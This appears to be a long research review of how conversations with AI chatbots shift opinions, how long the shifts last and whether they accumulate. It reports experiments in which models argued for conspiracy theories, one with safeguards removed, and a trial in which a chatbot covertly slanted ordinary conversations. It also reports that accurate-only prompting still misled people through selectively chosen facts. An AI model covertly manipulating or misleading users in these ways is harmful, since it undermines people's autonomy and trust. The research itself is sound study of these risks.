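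This gives 0.11 to 0.23 SD over one year and 0.36 to 0.64 SD over ten years. The ten-year change is only about three times the one-year change because some later changes cancel earlier ones, so multiplying a one-year figure by ten would greatly overstate the ten-year change. The formula leaves out any shift that the whole group shares.

The evidence on willingness to take risks is harder to turn into a rate of change. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) describes risk preferences as persistent and moderately stable, but not as fixed as standard economic theory assumes. They change over a person's life and after shocks such as economic crises and natural disasters. Stress and emotions also change them temporarily.

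How stable people's risk preferences appear depends heavily on how researchers measure them. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. Questions about people's willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61, while tasks such as choosing between lotteries had 0.25. At 0.25, two scores from a person who hasn't changed will differ by almost 1 SD on average. The average correlation between measures was only 0.17. A chatbot might therefore appear to change people's appetite for risk on one measure but not on another.

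### Music and other tastes

In *Where To Next?*, Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues (2021) analysed what 10,000 British Spotify users listened to over 18 quarters, from early 2016 to mid-2020. They sorted tracks into 4,430 genres and compared each person's mix of genres at different times using total variation, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no genres in common. On average, people moved further from their early-2016 listening as time passed.

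Between the first and second quarters of 2020, an average of about 39% of a person's listening mix shifted to other genres (a total variation of 0.389). Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown began around the end of the first quarter, so this change may not have been normal.

Some of the difference is also chance. If someone likes ten genres equally, picks each song at random and plays only 10 songs per quarter, the total variation between two quarters will average about 0.5, even though their taste hasn't changed. With 1,000 songs per quarter, it will average about 0.05. Sparse records can therefore make stable tastes look very changeable. Sanna Passino and colleagues also found year-to-year differences of 0.584 for restaurant reviews and 0.618 for film ratings. Chance probably affects these figures more, since most people review far fewer restaurants than they play songs.

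People's older listening helped predict what they would play next. When Sanna Passino and colleagues tuned a weighted average of each user's past listening, the best weighting gave an average of 36% to the latest quarter and 64% to everything before it. If every change in listening had been permanent, the latest quarter alone would have been the best predictor. People seem to return to old favourites, much as survey respondents return to their usual answers.

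Boredom is one reason for these returns. Psychologists have long studied an "inverted U" in musical taste, in which liking rises over the first few hearings and then falls. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) draws on that literature to study repeated exposure to music. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering* (2016) notes that liking for an item partly recovers after time away from it. A researcher who measures someone's liking at its peak and again a few weeks later might therefore mistake temporary boredom for a lasting decline.

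The main rates are difficult to compare because some describe a whole population and others describe individuals:

| Subject | Source | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Typical GSS item | Kiley and Vaisey | Under 0.5% of people per year change lastingly |
| Support for same-sex marriage, 1996–2022 | Fortune | Up 1.7 pp per year |
| Basic values | Replication Index | Average individual change of 0.11–0.23 SD in one year |
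| Mix of music genres | Sanna Passino and colleagues | Up to 39% of listening differs between two quarters |

Opinion on same-sex marriage shifted by about 0.3 points every eight weeks, on average. The hidden arguments in Kalla's eight-week trial moved people by an estimated 1 point, which is about four times as fast. The trial was too short to show whether a chatbot could keep up that pace for years.

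### Is there still a baseline without AI?

People's own estimates of how much they would have changed without AI are a poor substitute for measuring them repeatedly. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion", in which people of all ages said they had changed a lot in the past decade but expected to change little in the next. Exaggerated memories of past change could explain part of this gap, but that would also make people's estimates unreliable.

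Older panels are a better source, but they are not entirely free of AI. The GSS panels ended before the current chatbots existed, though many respondents already used social media and search engines. Spotify's records are even less suitable. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) explains that users find content both on their own and through algorithmic recommendations, so the drift in their listening includes whatever the recommendations caused. Data from further back avoid this problem, but opinion in the 1950s was responding to different events and media.

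Today's non-users are an imperfect comparison group for chatbot users. They may be older, less interested in technology or more suspicious of companies, and any of these could affect how their opinions change. They also read articles written with AI and talk to friends who use it. If those friends pass on a chatbot's arguments, the non-users' opinions will shift too, and the comparison will understate the chatbot's influence.

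Randomised trials make comparison easier because researchers only have to remove or alter the system under study for the control group, not all AI. But control participants may use similar systems on their own. If one conversation with a chatbot moves people by 7 points, and 30% of the control group have an equally persuasive conversation elsewhere, the measured effect will be 4.9 points. Researchers can ask both groups about their other AI use, or check it with participants' permission, but they can't easily prevent it in a trial that lasts for months.

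Taking AI away from people doesn't provide the missing baseline either. Someone who gives up a recommendation feed for two months still has the tastes they developed over ten years of using it. A two-month trial can measure what the feed does in that time, and perhaps how quickly some of its earlier effects fade. To measure the effect of all ten years, researchers would have needed a comparable group who never used the feed.

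## How far does one AI conversation move an opinion, and how long does it last?

When a capable chatbot argues for a policy in a conversation of around ten minutes, people's agreement with the policy usually rises by about 8 to 14 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Most of this change fades within months. In the longest follow-up so far, 1.9 of an initial 12.9 points remained after a median of ten months.

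### Beliefs about conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model tried to talk them out of it with evidence tailored to their own reasons, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% in relative terms, so someone who had rated it 80 out of 100 would end up at about 64. According to the paper, as quoted by Nieman Lab, the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

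According to the publisher's summary by Meagan Phelan, the researchers later found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, which warns readers of possible errors. The researchers think the findings still stand, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

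In the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, belief still fell by about 20% among the 2,044 people in the main analyses. In their summary, they say the effect "remained" after two months, but they don't say it was undiminished. Only the first of their two experiments, with 748 people after screening, included follow-ups at ten days and two months, so the evidence for persistence comes from a much smaller group.

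In their 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a theory and gave it an average rating of about 55. The table shows how far belief moved, in points, when different models argued for or against it:

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
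| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These experiments had no control group that skipped the persuasive conversation. The researchers relied on earlier studies in which people who chatted about something else hardly changed their opinions. They randomly assigned which side each participant heard, though, so the gap between the two columns is still a sound estimate of the model's influence. For GPT-4o without safeguards, that gap is almost 26 points.

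When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief in it fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses this task, though the other three recent models in the experiment usually complied.

In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. The share of participants willing to support the theory publicly, measured with mock social media posts, fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, even though private belief moved about as far in both cases.

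People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. The researchers didn't randomise either trait, but the average effect may still overstate the effect on people who use chatbots every day. These experiments also don't show how long a false belief would have lasted, because the corrections came straight afterwards. In the first experiment, the corrections left belief about 6 points below its starting level.

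### Opinions on policy

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

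Some participants instead read a single 200-word message from a model. A conversation was more persuasive than a message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so much of the influence comes from arguments that also work in a short text.

Bigger models persuaded people more, but other choices by developers mattered at least as much. Ten times more computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9 by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would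 change the person's mind most, and sending that one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, latest version) compares AI with human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Random members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

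Conversations with AI also affect how people plan to vote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* article by Lin and colleagues on voters in three countries as evidence that AI can shift candidate preferences. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of AI persuasion in two survey experiments. All four changed attitudes on the issue and increased support for candidates who shared the AI's position.

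Nearly all of these participants were paid and knew they would be having a conversation. Few people would spend 14 minutes typing to a political campaign's chatbot unpaid. The figures are therefore better estimates of how a conversation affects the people who have it than of what a campaign could achieve among the public.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot are asking for information or thinking aloud. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied this kind of conversation with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They randomly assigned about three quarters of participants to discuss a policy topic and the rest to chat about travel. They didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone, and they asked participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion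 partner.

About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots. Even on the same scale, these figures wouldn't be comparable with the 8 to 14 points above, because they count movement in either direction and include measurement noise, which came to about 17 points out of 100 in the earlier example. The noise is probably smaller when people answer twice within half an hour, but it must still account for some of the change. Hewitt and colleagues describe the average shifts as modest compared with those from models instructed to persuade.

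They were more interested in the direction of change, which they compared with the results of deliberative polls. These polls survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question rival experts. Proposals that had gained support in four earlier polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the policy discussion itself seems to have caused it.

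This is some reassurance that ordinary chatbot conversations push opinion in roughly the same direction as careful discussion. But only the deliberative polls brought opinions closer together, and they narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the 0 to 10 scale. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out and the party gap had barely changed. The increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the safer conclusion is that the AI conversations did not reduce disagreement. One possible reason is that chatbots tend to agree with their users more than other citizens do.

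The six models changed opinions by very similar amounts, even though participants liked some much more than others. For example, they rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. How much people enjoy a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

### Why these conversations change minds

The best-supported explanation for why AI persuades people is that it supplies a lot of information quickly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's experiences and listens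 without judging. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a more direct test in their comparison with human experts by making some of the AI models write at human length and speed. The human debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive. The limited AI did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

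This test changed message length, reply speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Participants' ratings support the information account, though. Scores for how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, while scores for feeling understood fell by about 7. Each extra claim also seems to add less than the one before. If every claim added 0.3 points, removing 25 would have reduced the AI's effect on opinion by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

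A larger number of claims might persuade people because each claim adds a little to the effect, because a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person, or because people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Persuaders who give more information do not necessarily give more accurate information. In the expert comparison, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

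In the conspiracy experiments, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. In 15% of those conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for it, its effect was 64% as large as standard GPT-4o's, largely because it selected true facts that created a false impression, which checking each claim separately might not reveal.

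The quality and tone of information also affect how far opinions move. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of a conversation with an AI model about a conspiracy theory, and most versions reduced belief in it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans read short AI messages about factual claims and matters of opinion. Detailed messages with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident messages also moved people's ratings, but they persuaded fewer people to switch sides. Some participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it took.

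Tailoring arguments to a person has had a surprisingly small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained models on data about people's age, gender and politics. On average, these methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than 1. These figures measure only the extra value of knowing about the person in advance. Models in the comparison group could also respond to what people said during the conversation, which may be part of why conversations beat fixed messages. The models also learned about people only from a short questionnaire, and a chatbot with cross-session memory might learn much more over a year.

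People may also defend their views less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments about everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a person and others with an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

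This effect may depend on the subject. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracies whether participants thought their partner was human or AI. People may have more to say in defence of a conspiracy theory they believe than of their exercise routine. Believing one is talking to an AI is also unlikely to explain most of the gap between AI and human experts, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. They suggest that long, rapid messages give listeners less opportunity to think of objections.

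### How quickly the effect fades

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o. In two sets of conversations, 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If an effect loses the same share of what is left each day, its half-life is:

half-life = days since the conversation × ln 2 / ln (1 / share remaining)

With 30 days and these two shares, the half-life comes out at 20 to 24 days. Other studies provide ways to check that curve.

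The most useful study is the expert comparison, in which 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed Americans for 18 weeks after they had talked with GPT-3.5 about legalising the sale of kidneys. Of the initial 632 participants, 350 remained at the end. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested 400 people on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Its chatbot asked questions and guided people through examples instead of arguing for a position.

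| Study | Time since conversation | Share remaining | Share predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheen | 1 week | 62% | 79–82% |
| Mahjabin and Baten | 2 weeks | About 100% | 62–67% |
| Sheen | 7 weeks | 33% | 19–24% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 2 months | Originally "undiminished" | 13–18% |
| Sheen | 18 weeks | 31% | 1–3% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Median 10 months | 14% | Under 0.02% |

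The ten-month result is the clearest evidence against a constant half-life. The curve would leave about 0.002 points of the original 12.9, but the researchers measured 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Even for the most recent participants, whom they contacted after five months, the curve would leave less than 0.2 points, so the effect must fade more slowly as time passes.

One curve that fits both political studies has a lasting part and a temporary part:

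share remaining = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5^(days / h)

Here h is the half-life of the temporary part, and a value of 15 to 19 days reproduces the one-month results. Another possibility is that the decline keeps slowing without ever stopping, as in:

share remaining = (1 + days)^(−b)

With b between 0.25 and 0.30, this formula also matches the one-month results. It predicts that 18% to 24% of the effect will remain after ten months, which is within the range of roughly 3% to 26% that the confidence interval allows. The available data don't show which of the two curves is right, but the choice makes little practical difference, because after five years the first would leave 14% of the effect and the second 11% to 15%.

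Both curves combine studies with different models, instructions and issues, so they are only rough guides. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the ten-month follow-up. Even so, an effect that lasts this long is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. A shift of 1.9 points from one 14-minute conversation is about as large as the average yearly rise in American support for same-sex marriage between 1996 and 2022, though the two are measured on different scales.

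Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Effects on behaviour may fade as well. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later the researchers found no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Sheen's data seem to support a slow decline, but they are too imprecise to settle the matter. At 18 weeks, people who had talked with the chatbot were 0.32 points more favourable to kidney sales than at the start, on a 9-point scale, while the control group was 0.04 points less favourable. That gap of 0.36 points is around 60% of the original effect in points. The table's figure of 31% compares the effects in SD. It is lower partly because changes in opinion varied more from person to person by then, which shrinks an effect measured in SD.

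Neither figure is reliable, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 points. The effect could have disappeared completely or not faded at all. The gap between the chatbot groups and the control group was no longer statistically significant at seven or 18 weeks. Sheen still concludes that the change lasted 18 weeks, because people in the chatbot groups remained significantly above their own starting point.

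The result on intellectual humility is also compatible with slow fading. Mahjabin and Baten's chatbot raised scores by 0.187 points more than the control conversation on a 7-point scale, and the estimate was the same two weeks later. But the confidence interval includes a loss of up to half of that gain, and a half-life of 20 to 24 days would mean a loss of only about a third by then. With a sample of this size, two weeks is too soon to tell slow fading from none.

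The two-month conspiracy result is harder to reconcile with the political studies. Under the curve with a lasting part, 20% to 23% of the effect would remain after two months, but the effect was originally described as undiminished. If that description was roughly right, something about the conspiracy conversations made their effects last longer.

How long a change of opinion lasts probably depends partly on what people hear afterwards. Someone who has become more favourable to a new tax will keep hearing arguments against it from politicians, newspapers and friends. Someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may hear little more about it unless they look for it. The General Social Survey panels also suggest that people tend to return to their usual answers on political questions. A participant who had never thought about kidney sales has no usual answer to return to, so a new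 opinion might be more stable, or the next argument they hear might change it again.

How long a change lasts could also depend on the kind of claim. A believer who learns that a supposedly suspicious photograph has an ordinary explanation loses a reason for the belief and may not find another. Support for a policy usually depends on weighing several goals, and the weight a person gives each one can drift back even if they remember every fact. In a second experiment, Sheen found that people with a vivid memory of their conversation had changed their attitudes more, but accurate memory of the argument made no difference. This suggests that effects fade partly for reasons other than forgetting the facts. It doesn't show that vividness makes opinions last, because people who changed their minds may find the conversation more memorable.

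The conspiracy and political studies also differed in how they chose participants, how they tailored the arguments and which models they used. To find out how much the topic matters, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different topics within one experiment and measure each group's opinions on several later dates.

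## Do weeks of conversations add up to larger changes?

There is little evidence so far that weeks of conversations add up to larger changes. In Kalla's eight-week trial, a chatbot that slipped arguments into ordinary conversations moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation (0.36 SD). Two other studies followed people through repeated AI conversations for about a month. Neither had a comparison group without such conversations, so these studies can't show how much change the AI caused.

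### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, the researchers decide when a participant will discuss a policy. Kalla left the timing to the participants in the covert group. Their chatbot argued against their view of an economic policy only when the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had the overt conversation afterward.

The overt conversation is also a check on the trial. Random assignment made the groups alike, so the people who heard covert arguments were probably no more stubborn than those in the overt conversation, who moved by 0.36 SD. The survey could evidently detect a change of mind. The difference must therefore come from something about the covert arguments or how often people heard them.

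A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.10 SD for the covert effect. This assumes that the 3,160 people were split equally into three groups, that none dropped out, and that first and last answers had a correlation of 0.65. The true effect could then be zero or three times the estimate, but it would be very unlikely to be close to 0.36 SD. Dropout would widen the interval.

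Covert persuasion, at its average pace of about 0.004 SD per week, would take about 85 weeks to match the single conversation. But that pace depended on how often people raised the policy, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may rarely bring it up.

The average covert effect is the share of people who heard the arguments multiplied by the average effect on those people. If the policy came up with everyone, the covert arguments were weak, moving people by 0.034 SD on average. If it came up with only one person in ten, the arguments were rare but strong, moving those people by 0.34 SD on average, almost as far as in the overt conversation.

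The trial's design offers a way to tell these cases apart. If the covert chatbot behaves like the unmodified one until the policy comes up, the people who raise the policy should be similar in both groups. Comparing only those people would show the effect of hearing the arguments. Counting how often they raised the policy would then make it possible to convert the weekly rate into a rate per exposure.

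Timing also favoured the overt conversation, which came at the end of the eight weeks. If an argument's effect halves every three weeks, an argument heard in week two would have only a quarter of its effect left in week eight.

Secrecy itself probably didn't weaken the covert arguments. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change its effect on their belief in a conspiracy theory. The estimated effect was 1.8 points weaker when people were told, with an interval from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was only half as persuasive among people who had read its instructions, which suggests that hiding the aim can make a chatbot more persuasive.

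A covert persuader has to stay inconspicuous, though, which may limit how much evidence it can bring into a conversation about something else. Evidence seems to be essential. In *Just the facts*, the only version that clearly did worse than the standard conversation was an AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

### Four weekly conversations on one topic

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italian adults talked with a language model once a week for four weeks, for a total of 3,080 conversations. Each participant discussed the same topic every week, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small Mistral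 model.

Participants wrote at least 50 words about their view and then exchanged ten messages with the model. Afterwards they rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100, the study's measure of conviction. They also rated how much the conversation had changed their views.

People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less convinced. Across the study's ratings, the median change between sessions was about 10 points in either direction. Carrillo and colleagues call this pattern inertia. Participants were more willing to say that a conversation had influenced them than to lower their conviction. The researchers treat these reports as evidence that participants felt influenced, not as proof of a lasting change in belief.

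The study can't show whether the first conversation changed anyone's mind, because participants first rated their conviction after it. If that conversation lowered everyone's conviction by 10 points and the next three did nothing, the four ratings would look just as stable as if none of the conversations had any effect.

The analysis of inertia could also miss slow drift. Carrillo and colleagues sorted the ratings into five categories and checked how often people moved between them. One category covered all ratings between 60 and 90, so someone whose rating fell from 88 to 62 over the four sessions would have counted as staying in the same category.

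Individual ratings were less steady than the word "inertia" suggests. A statistical model that accounted for each participant's usual level of conviction, their traits, the topic and features of the conversation explained only 44% of the variation in conviction. Most of the rest was movement from one session to the next. People may have been wavering around a personal level, as respondents in the General Social Survey panels seem to do, and some of the movement was surely measurement noise.

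The procedure may have helped participants resist, because in the first three rounds the website offered them ready-made replies, including one telling the model it was wrong. Those who stayed to the end may also have differed from other people, since only 814 of the 2,545 invited completed all four sessions.

The "only" in the paper's title claims more than these data support. People who trusted AI more reported more influence, but so did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of effortful thinking. These traits predicted how much influence people felt, and the study had no comparison group without AI conversations to show how conviction would have changed anyway. Trust probably does matter, because Costello and colleagues also found larger changes among people who trusted AI in experiments that measured belief before and after the conversation.

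### A month of checking the news with AI

Repeated conversations could also change how well people judge claims on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* with 67 American and British adults in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

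The AI argued for the correct answer, and people usually accepted it. They changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer and in about 1% of those they began with a right one. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points, and by 22, 15 and 26 points in the three sessions. People were therefore about as open to persuasion in the third session as in the first. Since each session used different items, these gains can't show whether repeated arguments about one claim add up.

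By contrast, unaided accuracy on the new items that followed the AI conversations was 15.3 points lower in week four than at the start, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 24 points. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may come to depend on the AI and lose some ability to spot fakes themselves.

Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before any help. Their accuracy on these items fell by 6.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. If people were permanently losing a skill, this accuracy should clearly decline too. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, with an interval of about −3.5 to 20.5 if their errors are independent. The data therefore can't establish that accuracy after AI use fell faster than accuracy before it.

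A sample of 67 is large enough to support the finding that accuracy on the later tests fell during the study, but the study's design makes it hard to say why. The researchers divided a pool of 49 news items among the three sessions, so the last session may have had harder fakes. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, which is consistent with either harder fakes or a loss of skill. Participants may also have grown bored. A control group judging the same items on the same dates without AI would have dealt with both problems.

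The small sample makes the size of the decline very uncertain. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so the group's accuracy in any one week is based on at most 268 answers. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. If people who were getting better at the task were more likely to leave, the decline could be an artefact of who remained.

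### Three models of accumulation

What weeks of conversation do to an opinion depends on how each new conversation combines with what is left of the earlier ones. In an additive model, every conversation has the same effect, *a*, and nothing fades. After *n* conversations:

total effect = n × a

In a saturating model, each conversation closes a share *k* of the remaining distance to a ceiling *M*. This could happen if people hear the most convincing arguments first and the later ones mostly repeat them:

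total effect = M × (1 − (1 − k)^n)

In a decaying model, each conversation adds *a*, but only a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one:

total effect = a × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation about the same policy every week, and the first conversation shifts their view by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In the saturating example below, the ceiling is 20 points and each conversation closes half the remaining gap. In the decaying example, the effect halves every three weeks (*r* = 0.79), close to the rate implied by the one-month follow-ups of Hackenburg and colleagues.

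| Model | After 1 conversation | After 4 | After 8 | Four weeks after the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Saturating | 10 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Decaying | 10 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 16.2 |

The additive model can't hold for long with effects this large, because a person who starts at 50 on a scale that ends at 100 can rise only 50 points. It is more plausible for very small effects.

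Researchers could tell the models apart by varying the number and spacing of conversations. If people had all eight conversations in eight days, the decaying model would predict a total of about 71 points instead of 41, while the other two predictions would stay the same. A follow-up after the last conversation would also help, since only the decaying model predicts a fall.

Real opinions may both saturate and decay. With the values in the example, a person who had one conversation a week would eventually reach about 17 points after each one and fall back to 13 before the next. If the conversations stopped, most of the change would fade, so a persuader would have to continue them to maintain it.

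There is some evidence that persuasion levels off within a single conversation as the AI says more. In *Just the facts*, telling the AI to be brief roughly halved its word count and cut the number of claims it made by about a third, with no credible loss of persuasion. A conversation a week later could still add to the effect, because by then the person may have forgotten some of the arguments or heard new objections.

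All three models can produce Kalla's covert effect after eight weeks, but their one-year forecasts differ greatly. If the policy came up once a week, the additive model predicts 0.22 SD after 52 weeks. The saturating model with the values above predicts 0.034 SD, the same as after eight weeks, and the decaying model predicts 0.04 SD.

The ten-month follow-up of the British policy conversations suggests that the decay model should include a small permanent effect. If 14% of each week's effect never faded and the rest halved about every 17 days, the total after a year would be about 0.09 SD. This is more than double the eight-week result but only a quarter of the effect of one overt conversation.

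In all of these models, later conversations are no more persuasive than earlier ones. But they could become more persuasive if a chatbot learned which arguments worked on a particular user, or if the user came to trust it or feel close to it. Such an increase would be hard to detect in eight weeks but could matter a lot over several years.

### Do experiments overstate real influence?

Kalla argues that they probably do, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A campaign has to win people's attention first, and Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects that to be very hard, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

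According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI chatbots to text with voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied had moved by 12 points, about as far as people move in experiments, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been only 0.2 points, which no ordinary poll could detect.

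This calculation supports Kalla's doubts about the total effect of such chatbots. It also shows why the lack of a visible change in an election is weak evidence of how persuasive the chatbots are once a conversation begins.

Tadepalli's evidence from election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and nobody randomly assigned voters to see them. Most importantly, watching an advertisement is not a conversation, so even if the advertisements failed, that wouldn't contradict experiments on conversations.

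Foreign influence operations that used OpenAI's models also had limited reach. In the company's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. Because the operations failed to find an audience, they provide little evidence about whether AI could have persuaded people.

Tadepalli also suspects that people who join such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This may be true of some policy experiments, in which people discuss issues they have rarely thought about. It is less convincing for the conspiracy experiments, where Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory, and talking with an AI still reduced their belief by about 20%.

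AI persuasion may still be cheaper than traditional campaigning once the cost of getting people's attention is included. Simon, who also thinks that attention is difficult to win, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes this cost and puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On these figures, AI would make campaigns somewhat cheaper but wouldn't transform them. Traditional methods are also currently easier to use on a large scale, according to PsyPost.

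The attention problem is much smaller for a company whose chatbot people already use every day. Kalla's covert condition is closer to that situation than any campaign is. Its small effect is the best reason to think that a politically slanted chatbot would change few minds on a given policy within two months. But the chatbot slanted its answers only when one subject came up. A company could make its chatbot raise a subject more often or slant its answers on hundreds of subjects, and the trial didn't test either.

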